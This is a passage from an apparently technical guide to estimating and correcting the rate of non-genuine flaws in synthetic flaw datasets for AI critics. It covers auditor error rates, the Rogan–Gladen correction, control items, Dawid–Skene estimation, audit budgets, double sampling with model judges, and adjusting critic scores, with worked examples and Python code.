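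When defenders can't expose a mutant, they can claim that it is equivalent. The mutant's creator must then submit a test or accept the claim. Creators accepted 1,000 claims and were wrong to do so in 658 cases, even though they had written the edits themselves. In another 640 disputes, they submitted a test that exposed the mutant.

The rules encouraged players to concede, because creators couldn't submit new mutants until the dispute ended. Conceding was the fastest way back into the game, though creators lost the points the mutant had earned. Straubinger and colleagues suggest that some players may have just wanted to move on. One class, a hash map, also accounted for 379 of the 658 errors. The result is therefore weak evidence about what careful experts can do, but it shows the danger of rewarding speed. Paying auditors a fixed amount per item could also encourage them to rush.

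For two of the classes, players also had to say whether they intended each new mutant to be equivalent. They were right for about 92% of the killable mutants, but for only 64% of the equivalent ones in one class and 54% in the other. As in the Cobol experiment, people found equivalent edits harder to recognise than real changes.

### What a runnable witness settles

A short script can search for a witness, an input on which the two versions give different outputs. This one compares the earlier `largest` function with the edited version, in which the first `>=` became `>`:

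```python
from itertools import product

for a, b, c in product(range(3), repeat=3):
    if largest(a, b, c) != largest_edited(a, b, c):
        print(a, b, c)
```

It prints nothing. The function only compares its three inputs, and these 27 combinations cover every possible order and tie, so the search proves the edit is equivalent. Most code has too many possible inputs for a complete search, so the auditor has to trace the edit's effects by hand. Alimadadi and Gharachorlu's examiners did this by checking assignments, calls, return values, exceptions, and input and output.

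A test that reproduces a reported problem shows how the code behaves, but not whether that behaviour is a flaw. Granberry and colleagues had an agent write tests for 1,064 functions that another agent had judged faulty, and the tests reproduced the problem in 1,050. Yet the blind reviewer rejected 29 of the 100 sampled bugs, mostly because the behaviour was intended or couldn't occur in practice. Often the user interface would have blocked the input.

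Of the sampled bugs that a test had triggered through a public entry point of the running application, the reviewer judged 82% real, compared with four of the 18 that a test had reproduced only by calling the function directly. These bugs occurred naturally and only one person rated them, so the rates may not carry over to inserted flaws. Still, auditors should try to trigger a flaw the way a user would.

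### Correcting the observed rate

Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave a correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

A positive result here means that the auditor judged a flaw not genuine. Sensitivity is therefore the share of non-genuine flaws that auditors reject, and specificity is the share of genuine flaws that they accept. With the Cobol programmers' error rates, sensitivity is 67% and specificity is 88%.

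Suppose auditors with these error rates review 1,000 flaws, of which 50 are not genuine. They correctly reject about 34 of the 50, but they also reject 114 (12%) of the 950 genuine flaws. They reject about 148 in total, so a dataset with 5% noise appears to have about 15%.

More than three-quarters of those rejections are wrong, although the auditors misjudge only 12% of the genuine flaws. The Code Defenders figure of 658 in 1,000 is also a share of rejections, so it can't be used as a false rejection rate.

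If r is the true noise rate and q is the observed one, the same reasoning gives

q = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the bad flaws that auditors catch, and the second counts the genuine flaws that they wrongly reject. Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 14.75%, this is (0.1475 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.88 − 1) = 5%.

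The raw rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to model judges and shows where the bias changes direction. For the Cobol error rates, the raw rate is too high when the true noise rate is below about 27% and too low when it is above that.

Ebadian and colleagues' noise estimate of about 14% assumes every verdict is correct. The table shows what the estimate would become at different auditor error rates, if these were the same in every stratum.

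| Genuine flaws rejected | Non-genuine flaws accepted | True noise if 14% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 2% | 40% | 21% |
| 5% | 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 12% | 33% | 4% |

The second row describes reviewers who mostly trust the description, and the last uses the Cobol figures. These rows are not findings about the actual reviewers, but their spread is wider than the published interval of 9% to 19% noise.

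### The corrected interval

Suppose auditors with the Cobol error rates reject 44 of 300 sampled flaws. The raw rejection rate is 14.7%, with a Wilson interval of 11.1% to 19.1%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The corrected estimate is 4.8%. If the team knew the error rates exactly, it could correct the two ends of the interval in the same way, which gives a range of 0% to 13%. But the team has to estimate the error rates too, which adds more uncertainty. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

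[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of sampled flaws, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of genuine and non-genuine items used to measure the auditors' errors. Lee and colleagues recommend a version with small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples:

```python
from math import sqrt

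def corrected_interval(rejected, n, good_accepted, n_good,
                       bad_rejected, n_bad, z=1.96):
    q = (rejected + z**2 / 2) / (n + z**2)
    sp = (good_accepted + 1) / (n_good + 2)
    se = (bad_rejected + 1) / (n_bad + 2)
    j = se + sp - 1
    r = (q + sp - 1) / j
    v_sp = sp * (1 - sp) / (n_good + 2)
    v_se = se * (1 - se) / (n_bad + 2)
    centre = r + 2 * z**2 * (r * v_se - (1 - r) * v_sp)
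    var = (q * (1 - q) / (n + z**2)
           + (1 - r)**2 * v_sp + r**2 * v_se) / j**2
    half = z * sqrt(var)
    return max(0, centre - half), min(1, centre + half)
```

If the team had measured the Cobol error rates on 100 genuine and 100 non-genuine items, the interval would have been 0% to 17%, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be very useful.

More accurate auditors make the correction far more practical. Suppose they reject 24 of 300 sampled flaws, and tests on items with known answers show that they accept 98 of 100 genuine flaws and reject 45 of 50 bad ones. The corrected estimate is that 6.8% of the flaws are bad, with an interval of 1.3% to 11.6%. The uncorrected estimate is 8%, with an interval of 5.4% to 11.6%.

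### Measuring errors with control items

A control item is one whose status the team already knows. The team mixes control items into the sample without telling the auditors which they are, uses them to calculate the auditors' sensitivity and specificity, and leaves them out of the noise count.

For genuine controls, the team can use flaws that have a working witness and where the tampered version violates a clear sentence in the task. It can also make non-genuine controls fairly easily, either by attaching a false description to a genuine flaw or by making an edit it can prove is equivalent to the original.

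A compiler can supply some of these proofs. Straubinger and colleagues compiled and optimised each surviving mutant and checked whether the result was identical to the original program's. This identified an estimated 41.5% of the equivalent mutants, including one that only split a declaration and an assignment into two lines. The method missed a mutant that took the absolute value of a list index, which is never negative.

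If all the controls are as easy as the first example, auditors will look better than they are, so the set needs difficult items of both kinds. A good example is a genuine control from the same study that made the code check whether a string contains two hyphens anywhere, instead of whether it starts with them. Only an unusual input exposes the difference.

Using equal numbers of genuine and bad controls is inefficient when noise is low. In the example with 24 rejections, the 100 genuine controls account for 48% of the variance, the 50 bad ones for less than 2%, and the sample itself for the rest. The genuine controls contribute more than the bad ones because nearly all the sampled flaws are genuine, so even a small error in specificity affects many verdicts. The most efficient mix in this case is about six genuine controls for every bad one. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about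 ten of each and using the results to decide how to divide the remainder.

Control items with certain answers are scarcer for research proposals, but a technique for checking AI models offers a partial substitute. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask a model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one, so the error can be detected without knowing which claim is true.

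An audit could show half of its auditors the real change, from the original design to the tampered one, and the other half the reverse change with an equally plausible description. At most one of the two changes can make the experiment worse. If auditors accepted 85% of the real changes and 30% of the reversed ones, there would be 115 acceptances for every 100 pairs, so at least 15 would be false. This would reveal auditors who agree with whatever they read, but not those who consistently prefer the wrong design.

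### When the correction fails

The correction gives a negative noise rate if, for example, auditors wrongly reject 5% of genuine flaws but reject only 3% of the sample overall. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a model's judgements of 65,704 pairs, set negative estimates to zero. The model's specificity was 91 out of 94, so the estimate was negative whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. A team that also sets negative estimates to zero should still report the upper limit on the noise rate.

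The correction also becomes unstable when auditors are not much better than chance. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect auditor and 0 for one who guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that the variance grows with 1/J², so halving J doubles the width of the interval if everything else stays the same. Earlier work in epidemiology found that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one. If J is low, improving the review is better than relying on the formula.

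The most serious problem is that auditors' error rates on control items may differ from their error rates on the sample. In the example with 24 rejections, auditors accepted 98% of the genuine controls. If they accepted only 94% of the genuine flaws in the sample, the correct estimate would be 2.4%, not 6.8%.

Fiedler's tests of model judges show how much error rates can vary with the material. When Mistral Large marked biology answers, its J was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. In one case, using a single set of error rates to compare two models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Human auditors may be more consistent, but an audit that compares two tampering models should still use separate controls for each.

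Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing error rates. They show that the correction still works when the control set has a different mix of good and bad items from the sample, provided that an auditor's chance of error depends only on whether a flaw is genuine. In practice, the chance of error probably also depends on how subtle the flaw is and how persuasively it is described.

The team can avoid this assumption by rechecking part of the sample more thoroughly. Suppose auditors reject 44 of 300 flaws and accept 256. A panel of experts, with more time and a working witness where possible, reviews all 44 rejections and a random 64 of the acceptances. It confirms ten of the rejections and finds that one of the accepted flaws is not genuine. Because the panel reviewed a quarter of the acceptances, that one represents four, so the estimate is that 14 of the 300 flaws, or 4.7%, are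 not genuine.

Rechecking only the rejections, most of which are wrong, would remove false rejections but leave every false acceptance in place. Most of the remaining uncertainty is also in the acceptances, since one bad flaw in 64 is compatible with about 1 to 21 in all 256. Fiedler tested a related method, PPI++, which adjusts the judge's overall result using a subset with known answers, and found that it worked better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor. Neither method helps if the panel makes the same mistakes as the auditors.

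### What repeated labels can recover

If several auditors judge the same items, a majority vote removes some of their errors. If three auditors had the Cobol error rates and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would reject only 4% of genuine flaws but still accept 25% of bad ones. A dataset with 5% noise would then appear to have 7.5%, rather than the 15% it would appear to have with a single auditor.

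Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. They developed the method for patient records, but it works in the same way for an audit:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each auditor's error rates by comparing their verdicts with the provisional answers.
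3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is bad, which gives more weight to the more accurate auditors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This needs at least three auditors. Two auditors produce only three independent figures: how often both reject an item, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. But each auditor has two error rates and the dataset has a noise rate, which makes five unknowns, so many different combinations would fit the same results. Three auditors produce seven figures for seven unknowns.

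According to Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, three auditors are enough if each one's verdicts carry some information and their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. The team also has to assume that at least one particular auditor is more likely to reject a bad flaw than a good one, since otherwise the method can't distinguish "genuine" from "not genuine".

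Two auditors can be enough if they judge two groups of items with different noise rates, which gives six figures for six unknowns. This requires each auditor's error rates to be the same in both groups. Using easy and hard items as the groups would be risky, because auditors will presumably make more mistakes on the hard ones.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose three auditors review 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are not genuine. In 60 of these, the edit plainly changes nothing, and all three auditors reject them. The other 40 rest on a common misunderstanding of how a library works, which all three auditors share, so they accept them. Because the auditors agree on all 1,000 items, the method estimates that they make no mistakes and that the noise rate is 6%, when it is actually 10%.

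More auditors with the same training would not fix this. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the judges' rates of accepting false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5%, independent judges would both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept about 2.5%, and if the worse judge also makes every mistake the better one makes, they would both accept 5%. The usual checks for disagreement would miss all of these cases.

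Choosing auditors with different backgrounds should help, but perhaps only modestly. When Gorbett and colleagues paired AI models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. Shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on another measure it rose slightly. The judges' own accuracy mattered at least as much as whether they came from different families. Human experts may differ from one another more than these models do, but choosing a less accurate auditor just for variety would be unwise.

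To find a shared blind spot, a team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the auditors' beliefs. For code, that could be a test of what a library does. For a disputed experiment proposal, it may mean running both versions of the experiment, which is usually practical only for a few small experiments.

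## What an audit costs and how to spend less

Expert time makes up nearly the whole cost of an audit, and many teams avoid paying for it. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 AI practitioners and 10 experts in responsible AI for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. The practitioners said they mostly validate synthetic data by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" it. Such checks might take an afternoon, but they don't produce a noise rate or an interval around it. An audit of 200 flaws takes roughly 50 to 370 hours, depending on how hard the flaws are to judge and how many people read each one.

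### How long one item takes

The closest published timings come from related tasks. Straubinger and colleagues cite two for equivalent mutants. Schuler and Zeller reported 15 minutes to classify one mutant by hand, while Yao and colleagues spent six person-months on 1,230 mutants. At 160 working hours a month, the second figure works out to about 47 minutes per mutant, roughly three times as long for what seems to be the same task.

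Other timings come from tasks that need more reading. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of correct and flawed solutions with expert annotations, and the clinicians who worked on the medical dataset reported a median of 29 minutes per question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers, who had about ten minutes per proposal.

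| Task | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a mutant is equivalent | 15 minutes | Schuler and Zeller |
| Decide whether a mutant is equivalent | About 47 minutes | Yao and colleagues |
| Find the problems in a piece of code and write a critique | Median of about 50 minutes | McAleese and colleagues |
| Answer a medical exam question and evaluate a model's long answer | Median of 29 minutes | Recchia and colleagues |
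| Score a research proposal alone, then discuss it with a colleague | About 10 minutes | Baig and colleagues |

An auditor who has the reference description knows where to look, so judging a flaw should be quicker than writing a critique from scratch, though giving evidence for each answer adds time. Fifteen minutes seems a fair guess for short functions with tests, and 50 minutes for longer or more specialised work. A pilot of 20 items will give a better figure than these guesses.

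A low figure can also mean that the review was superficial. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong, a discussion site, doubted that ten minutes was enough to form a considered opinion of a research proposal.

### Why subtle flaws take longer

Some flaws can only be judged by a specialist. CriticGPT's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and look things up, but McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular library. For the graduate-level science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, 17 of the 20 experts had a relevant PhD, and Recchia and colleagues still had to reassign questions when someone lacked the expertise. Specialists cost more per hour, and budgets rarely include the time needed to find them.

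An auditor also needs an unusual input to trigger a subtle flaw. If a cache malfunctions only after its thousandth entry, the auditor can't see the flaw without writing a script to add that many entries.

The slowest items are often the ones with no flaw. If no input makes the two versions behave differently, the auditor has no clear point at which to stop searching and may use up the whole time limit. Suppose a genuine flaw takes ten minutes and a false one takes an hour. With 10% noise, the average is 15 minutes per item, and false flaws account for 40% of the total time. With 30% noise, the average rises to 25 minutes, so noisier datasets take longer to audit.

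Even a long review doesn't always settle whether a flaw is genuine. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that search whole code repositories for bugs, one of the researchers graded 180 of the agents' findings and was unsure about 43.

### A budget for 200 flaws

The table below gives the expert hours needed to audit 200 flaws, assuming that each auditor rejects 20 of them and that two auditors would disagree on 20. An adjudicator settles each disagreement, which takes twice as long as an ordinary review because the disputed flaws are harder to judge.

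| Plan | 15 minutes per review | 50 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 50 hours | 167 hours |
| One auditor, with a second reader for 65 items and an adjudicator | 73 hours | 242 hours |
| Two auditors | 100 hours | 333 hours |
| Two auditors and an adjudicator | 110 hours | 367 hours |

At an assumed $100 an hour, the cheapest plan costs $5,000 and the most expensive about $37,000, excluding control items. Sixty control items would add 15 hours per auditor at the faster pace and 50 at the slower one.

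Adjudication takes little time compared with the second reading it requires. Making the estimate more precise takes more. If 10% of the 200 flaws are bad, the 95% interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. Halving its width, to 8.1% to 12.3%, takes 800 flaws. For one auditor, the extra 600 flaws take 150 hours at 15 minutes each, or 500 hours at 50 minutes each.

Auditing more flaws won't correct the auditors' mistakes. At the faster pace of 15 minutes per reading, a team with 100 hours could read 400 flaws once or 200 flaws twice. If it has no evidence about its auditors' accuracy, some second readings are more useful than reading another 200 flaws.

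### Removing work before the experts start

A program can dispose of the most trivial false flaws at almost no cost. For Python, this function ignores comments and formatting when it compares two versions:

```python
import ast

def same_code(original, edited):
    return ast.dump(ast.parse(original)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(edited))
```

If it returns `True`, the edit changed nothing that runs. At Meta, stripping comments removed most of the equivalent mutants that the automatic detector had missed. Code Defenders, the testing game, strips whitespace from Java code before comparing a mutant with the original. It also stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the stripped code and rejects any mutant already seen in that game. Stripping all whitespace would be a mistake in Python, where indentation carries meaning.

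Comparing compiled code catches a few more equivalent mutants than comparing source code. For example, replacing `60 * 60` with `3600` changes the source, but Python compiles both to the same instructions. Even the optimised comparison that Straubinger and colleagues used for Java missed more than half of the equivalent mutants.

Removing bad flaws with a program before the audit saves more than the few minutes it takes to review each one, because it also reduces the sample the auditors need. Suppose 10% of a dataset's flaws are bad and a program can identify and remove six of every ten bad ones. The noise rate falls to about 4.3%, and for a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the auditors need to review about 174 flaws instead of 384. The team has to run the program before freezing the dataset so that the estimate describes the flaws that remain. If the pipeline already requires each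 flaw to make a test fail, the program will find few bad ones to remove.

Another way to save auditors' time is to have the person or model that inserts the flaw also find a witness and supply the output each version gives for it. A script then runs both versions and confirms the outputs.

If finding an input takes 8 of an auditor's 15 minutes, supplying working witnesses saves about 27 hours on 200 flaws. The auditor still has to judge whether the difference each witness shows breaks a requirement, matters to a user and matches the description. Flaws without a working witness should go into their own stratum, because deleting them all, though simpler, would bias the dataset towards flaws that are easy to trigger.

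### Fewer second readings and an earlier stop

A second reader only needs to check the rejections and a random sample of the acceptances, as in the panel recheck described earlier. In the budget above, that means all 20 rejections and 45 of the 180 acceptances. This plan takes a third less time than giving every flaw to two auditors and an adjudicator.

A team can also stop reading once the estimate is precise enough, provided that it pays for the extra looks at the data. One simple way is to fix four checkpoints in advance, at 100, 200, 300 and 400 flaws, and to use a 98.75% interval at each. Each interval has a 1.25% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that any of the four misses is at most 5%. In the `wilson` function, this means setting `z` to 2.5 instead of 1.96. (The Wilson interval is approximate, so a strict guarantee needs Clopper–Pearson.)

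Suppose the team will stop when the margin of error is 6 percentage points or less. If the auditors reject 3% of the flaws, they can stop after 100. If they reject 10%, they can stop after 200, and if they reject 30%, they need all 400. A team that planned a single fixed sample without knowing the rejection rate would assume the worst case, 50%, and review 267. Checking in stages therefore saves work when the rejection rate is low and adds work when it is high. A team with a good guess from a pilot should probably fix the sample size in advance.

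### Combining a model's verdicts with human ones

A model can read every flaw in the dataset for much less than an expert would charge. Paina and colleagues paid $0.86 per finding to have a panel of models check 900 bug reports. An expert who spends 15 minutes on a finding at $100 an hour costs $25.

The model's verdicts are not accurate enough to be the answer, but they can make a human sample more informative. In double sampling, the model judges all the flaws and humans judge a random sample of them. The team then estimates the noise rate as

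r = F × a + (1 − F) × c

Here, F is the share of the whole dataset that the model rejects. In the human sample, a is the share of the model's rejections that the humans also reject, and c is the share of its acceptances that the humans reject.

Take a dataset of 12,000 flaws, of which the model rejects 1,080, so F is 9%. Auditors review 300 at random:

| | Humans reject | Humans accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
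| Model rejects | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Model accepts | 4 | 266 | 270 |
| Total | 24 | 276 | 300 |

From the human verdicts alone, the estimate is 8%, with a margin of about 3.1 percentage points. Double sampling gives

0.09 × 20/30 + 0.91 × 4/270 ≈ 7.3%

with a margin of about 2.0 points. The estimate is lower because the sample happened to contain slightly too many of the flaws that the model rejects (10% instead of 9%), and the formula corrects for that. A human-only audit would need more than 600 reviews to achieve the same margin. The model has saved over 300 reviews, or at least 75 hours at 15 minutes each.

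Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to do this, and also works when the verdicts are scores instead of yes or no. It starts from the model's rate and adds the average difference between the human and model verdicts in the sample:

r = F + (human rejections − model rejections) / n

In the example, this gives 9% + (24 − 30)/300 = 7%, with a margin of 2.4 points. It is less precise here because it gives the model's verdicts full weight despite their mistakes. PPI++, the version that Fiedler tested on model judges, gives the verdicts less weight when they are less reliable. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best weight gives the same estimate as the double-sampling formula.

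The model removes a share of the variance roughly equal to the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. The correlation is 0.72 in this example, so the model removes about half the variance.

The model must be different from the one that filtered the dataset, or at least have a different prompt, because the original filter accepted everything that is left. The team should settle the prompt before looking at the human verdicts, because tuning it on the sample would make the model look better than it is. The method treats the human verdicts as correct, so it does not account for auditors' mistakes.

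### Why a model can't simply replace the auditors

Using the model's verdicts alone in the example would give a noise rate of 9%. With 12,000 verdicts, the usual formula would give a margin of error of only half a percentage point, which is far too narrow. The formula accounts only for chance, and the model's errors don't average out as the dataset grows. A model that accepts every flaw with a persuasive description will still do so in a dataset ten times the size.

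The panel in *PROBE* had this kind of bias. Two cheaper models judged each finding, and a second pair took over if they disagreed. All of them were instructed to produce a working demonstration of the bug. Paina and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of the researcher who graded 180 findings blind. The panel and the researcher agreed on 93% of the 131 findings that both decided, with a kappa of 0.77.

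That is good agreement, but every disagreement went the same way. The panel confirmed all 103 findings that the researcher confirmed, and also 9 of the 28 that the researcher rejected. It put the share of false findings at 15%, compared with the researcher's 21%. The panel also confirmed 35 of the 43 findings that the researcher was unsure about. The researcher may have been wrong about some of the nine. If not, the panel's 15% is too low, and running the panel on more findings would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

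### PROBE's model auditor

Paina and colleagues also used a model to audit the benchmark itself, which consists of 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects later fixed. Each record lists a bug as already present at a given place in an earlier snapshot of the code. Nobody inserted these bugs, but the records can be wrong in much the same way as records of synthetic flaws.

The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, had to try to prove each record wrong. It could run the old code and search the project's history. It had to carry out seven checks and support each with a citation, such as a line of code or the output of a command. Commit messages and issue reports didn't count as evidence, because they give the fixer's own account of the problem. The auditor could reject a record only if it established one of four grounds:

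- The faulty code, or the condition that triggers the fault, arrived after the snapshot.
- The behaviour was intentional, or the project had never promised the missing feature.
- The bug was somewhere else.
- The code contradicted the harm that the record described.

These rules make a rejection easier to check than a bare verdict. However, the prompt deliberately gives no ground for rejecting a change with no observable effect, because that depends on judging two pieces of code equivalent, "which no command settles". In a synthetic flaw dataset, an auditor with these instructions would accept edits that leave the code equivalent. The auditor would also accept a description that gave the wrong mechanism, as long as the record still identified the right bug.

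The model auditor rejected 209 records, or 8.5%. The researchers then labelled a stratified sample of 100 records without seeing the model's verdicts. They rejected 12 of the sampled records and the model had rejected 17, but only six were rejected by both. The researchers reported a kappa of 0.29 and kept the whole set.

That was a sensible decision. If the 100 records were typical of those that the model accepted and rejected, double sampling puts the share of bad records at

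0.085 × 6/17 + 0.915 × 6/83 ≈ 9.6%

with a margin of about 5.5 percentage points. This is close to the model's own 8.5%, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Deleting the 209 records would have removed about 135 good ones and left about 160 bad ones behind.

The model would also have saved little human work. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is about 0.32, so the model removes only about 10% of the variance. Prediction-powered inference that gave the model's verdicts full weight would have been less precise than using the human verdicts alone. A team should test its model against a pilot set of human verdicts before relying on the savings in the earlier example.

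### Models and research proposals

A model can't run anything to check a research proposal, and *TASTE* gives some idea of how well it can judge proposals without doing so. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 model-written proposals, with four researchers on each. For each set of 15 proposals, a researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and then 60 minutes discussing them with a partner, which came to 90 hours across all researchers. After dropping the less certain judgements, the team had 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred.

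On those pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most others were near the 50% expected from guessing. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. A judge that is right 60% of the time on an even choice has a correlation of about 0.2 with the correct answers. Using such a judge in double sampling would reduce the number of human reviews by about 4%.

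This probably understates how well models would audit tampered proposals, because a tampered proposal contains a specific change that someone meant to be harmful, while choosing the more promising of two ideas is a matter of taste. Three strong models all picked the original in more than half of the items that Ebadian and colleagues tested, but auditors most need help with the other items.

The errors that Baig and colleagues traced suggest some easy improvements. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so running both orders and averaging the results is worthwhile. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5's accuracy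 also rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting.

Discussion took 40% of the researchers' time, and it seems to have helped only where they ended up confident. Among judgements they made with strong confidence, agreement with colleagues outside the discussion rose from 59% before it to 68% after. Across all judgements, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. An audit could save money by having auditors discuss only the items on which they disagree.

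### When to review every item

Auditing a sample measures noise but removes very little of it. In the dataset of 12,000 flaws, reviewers who check 300 find 24 bad ones and leave more than 800 in place. Reviewing every flaw removes nearly all the bad ones, but takes 3,000 hours at 15 minutes each. The time needed to find each bad flaw depends on how common they are. At 8% noise, it takes an average of 12.5 reviews, or about three hours. At 2%, it takes 50 reviews, or more than twelve hours.

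Recchia and colleagues paid for full review in *FindTheFlaws*, which was possible because its datasets are small. For a set of 650 programming problems, half of them with a bug inserted by GPT-4, two programmers independently judged every solution. To call a solution incorrect, they had to supply a test case that it failed. A third reviewer, a university lecturer, was needed only for the 32 cases (5%) in which the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label.

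Elsewhere in *FindTheFlaws*, experts improved the flaws as well as checking them. For the graduate-level science questions, they revised 165 of the model's draft flawed solutions and accepted 33 unchanged. In a set of theorem-based problems, manual review reduced 187 candidates to 95, partly because the model had failed to insert a reasonable error and partly because the original solutions were wrong or too brief to verify. The team could have learned from a sample that these drafts were poor, but someone would still have had to rewrite them.

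Full review doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong, or whether British and American practice differed, so they marked these questions as unreliable and excluded them from their results.

Reviewing every item is worth the money for a benchmark of a few hundred flaws that many teams will use to compare critics, because each bad item distorts every later comparison. It also makes sense when experts can repair items as they read. For training data with tens of thousands of flaws, a sample is usually all a team can afford, and moderate noise does less harm.

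If a good model has already read every flaw, a useful compromise is for experts to review only the ones it rejected. In the double-sampling example, they could review all 1,080 rejected flaws in about 270 hours. They would find roughly 720 of the 880 bad flaws, or one for every one and a half reviews. About 1.5% of the flaws that the model accepted would be bad. With a model as weak as *PROBE*'s auditor, the same effort would leave most of the bad flaws in the dataset.

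## Using the estimate

A residual noise rate changes the interpretation of every critic score on the dataset and helps a team decide whether to repair the data before training on it. One rate for the whole dataset is often not enough, though, because non-genuine flaws are concentrated among the items that critics miss.

### Correcting a critic's score

Suppose a critic catches 80% of the flaws in a dataset, and the noise rate estimated from an audit is 10%. The critic's score should probably be higher than 80%, because it correctly didn't flag many of the non-genuine flaws. To calculate how much higher, the team also needs to know how often the critic gets credit for catching a flaw that isn't genuine.

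Let c be the observed catch rate, r the residual noise rate, f the rate of credit on non-genuine flaws, and t the catch rate on genuine flaws. Then

c = (1 − r) × t + r × f

The first term covers the genuine flaws and the second covers the others. Solving for t gives

t = (c − r × f) / (1 − r)

If c is 80% and both r and f are 10%, the catch rate on genuine flaws is (0.80 − 0.01) / 0.90, or about 88%.

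The correction lowers the score if f is higher than c. A team that knows nothing about f can calculate t at both extremes. In this example, t is 89% if the critic never gets credit for a non-genuine flaw and 78% if it always does.

The value of f depends partly on the scoring rule. If a critic gets credit for calling a program faulty, any false alarm on a harmless edit counts as a catch. If its critique has to match the reference description, a false alarm counts only when it repeats the description's mistake. That should be rarer, but it could happen often when similar models wrote the description and the critique.

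The flaws that auditors reject can be used to estimate f. If they rejected 30 of 300 flaws and the critic had received credit for three of those 30, the estimate of f is 10%. This estimate is rough, with a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 25.6%, but an error of 10 percentage points in f changes t by only about 1 point, while the same error in r would change it by nearly 9.

This function carries the uncertainty in both numbers through to the corrected score:

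```python
from math import sqrt

def genuine_catch_rate(c, n, rejected, credited, z=1.96):
    r = rejected / n
    f = credited / rejected
    t = (c - r * f) / (1 - r)
    var_r = r * (1 - r) / n
    var_f = f * (1 - f) / rejected
    half = z * sqrt((t - f)**2 * var_r + r**2 * var_f) / (1 - r)
    return t, t - half, t + half
```

For the example, the calculation gives 88%, with an interval of 85% to 91%. It treats c as exact, which is reasonable if the critic has reviewed every flaw in the dataset. The approximation is poor with fewer than about ten rejections, so recalculating t at both ends of the Wilson interval for r is safer in that case.

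The values of r and f have to come from the same verdicts. Suppose 5% of the flaws are not genuine, but auditors with the error rates from the Cobol experiment reject about 15%. If the true f is 10%, a critic with an observed score of 80% catches 84% of the genuine flaws. A team that combined the raw 15% with an f of 10%, measured on control items, would get 92%. If it measured f on the rejected flaws instead, it would get about 67%, because most of those flaws are genuine and the critic caught most of them. The corrected score would then be 82%, much closer to the true 84%. Using the corrected noise rate of 5% with the f from the control items would also work.

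This protection fails if auditors and the critic struggle with the same flaws. Auditors would then wrongly reject subtle flaws that the critic had missed, and the correction would stop counting those misses against the critic.

### Why noise collects among the misses

A critic misses most non-genuine flaws and, if it is any good, few genuine ones. The share of its misses that are not genuine is

r × (1 − f) / (1 − c)

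For the critic that scores 80%, the share is 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.20 = 45%. It grows as critics improve. The table keeps r and f at 10%.

| Catch rate on genuine flaws | Observed catch rate | Share of misses that are not genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 20% |
| 80% | 73% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 67% |
| 100% | 91% | 100% |

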